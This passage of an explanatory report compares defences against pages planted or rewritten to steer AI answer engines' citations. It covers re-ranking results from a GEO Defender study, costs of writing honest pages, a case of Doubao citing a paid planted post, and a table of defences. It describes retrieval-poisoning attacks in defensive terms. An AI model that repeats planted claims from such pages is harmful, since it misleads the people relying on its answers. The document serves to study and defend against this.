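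*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against pages that contain nothing false but have been rewritten to attract citations. The defence, GEO Defender, combines a re-ranker trained to place ordinary pages above rewritten ones with written guidelines for the answering model. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent. Use of the other pages was 94 per cent of what it had been without an attack. A perplexity filter left the attack's success rate at 50.0 per cent, and a general instruction to scrutinise sources left it at 47.0 per cent.

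Each test question came with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page, so Li and colleagues did not test sparsely documented topics. If a topic has only one page, moving it down the list has no effect. The researchers also stress that the features attackers add, such as statistics and citations, are equally typical of good pages. A museum that has carefully documented its collection might therefore have its page moved down by mistake.

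### Who would write the missing pages

Adding honest texts worked well in the benchmark, but somebody has to write them. A county archive could put a village's history online, and a company could list the countries where it has no shop. Fact-checkers can investigate rumours, and models reject fabrications more often when they have been fact-checked. But hardly anyone earns money from a careful page that few people read. Demand Media filled such gaps with $15 articles, but most of them had little substance.

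Suppose a careful page takes a local historian a day and costs $200. Three such pages by different people cost $600. In the cost model, they raise the number of planted pages an attacker needs from one to four, and the attacker's costs from $2 to $8. Doing this for a thousand villages would cost $600,000, which is very poor value if the only aim is to make attacks more expensive. The better reason to pay for the pages is that they also give people correct answers for years, even when nobody is attacking.

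Language models could write the pages for much less, as GPT-4o-mini did in the benchmark, but the experimenters there already knew the right answers. A model that writes a village's history without sources only adds another unreliable page. A hundred such pages might well agree without containing any independent evidence.

Search companies can probably find the gaps most easily, because they see what people ask and how poor the results are. For a few years, Google ran a service called Question Hub that passed unanswered questions to publishers. A public list of gaps would also help attackers.

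Honest writers can't be the first to publish about a newly coined term. The seller can publish a page about a name as soon as they choose it, whereas an honest writer has to notice the name and investigate it first. Doubao cited a post about PedoSAT less than 90 minutes after Liu and colleagues had paid for it. Nobody can write a warning about every possible name in advance either, since alternating consonants and vowels gives more than a million six-letter names. A correction may even spread the term further, as Germain suspects the BBC's article did with his hot-dog title.

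A complete register avoids this race because a name's absence from it is a reason for suspicion. Britain's financial regulator lists the firms it has authorised, so a chatbot that checked the list could warn people about an invented investment company on the day it appeared. Few subjects have such a register. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration does not approve food supplements before they go on sale, so Ulvexa's lack of approval would prove nothing.

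The table compares the defences by the number of honest sources that address the claim. "A few" means roughly three to five. The entries for "none" and "one" are mostly inferred from how the defences work, since researchers have rarely tested them on topics with so few sources.

| Defence | None | One | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Can reveal that the seller wrote every page | Can favour the honest page if its publisher has a track record | Help to weigh pages that disagree | Help to expose imitations, less so on open platforms |
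| A vote among passages | Supports the planted claim | No guarantee | With three, withstands one or two planted passages | With ten, withstands four to nine |
| Threshold of three independent sources | Stops a lone planted page, but not a well-disguised group | Blocks the honest answer too | Works if the honest sources pass as independent | Lets the honest answer through, but a disguised group may pass too |
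| Cluster filters such as TrustRAG | Leave only prior knowledge, which is no help with an invented name | May discard the honest page | Nearly stop the attack, but lose correct answers | Still discard honest texts |
| Re-ranking | Has no honest page to move up | Could move the honest page up, but untested | Probably helps | Cut use of the rewritten page from 45 to 10 per cent on GPT-5.5, or 5 per cent with written guidelines |
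| Adding honest pages | Gives the system a first honest page, but only after someone notices the term | A second page outvotes one planted page | Sharply reduced attacks in the laboratory | Helps only if the new pages rank high enough |
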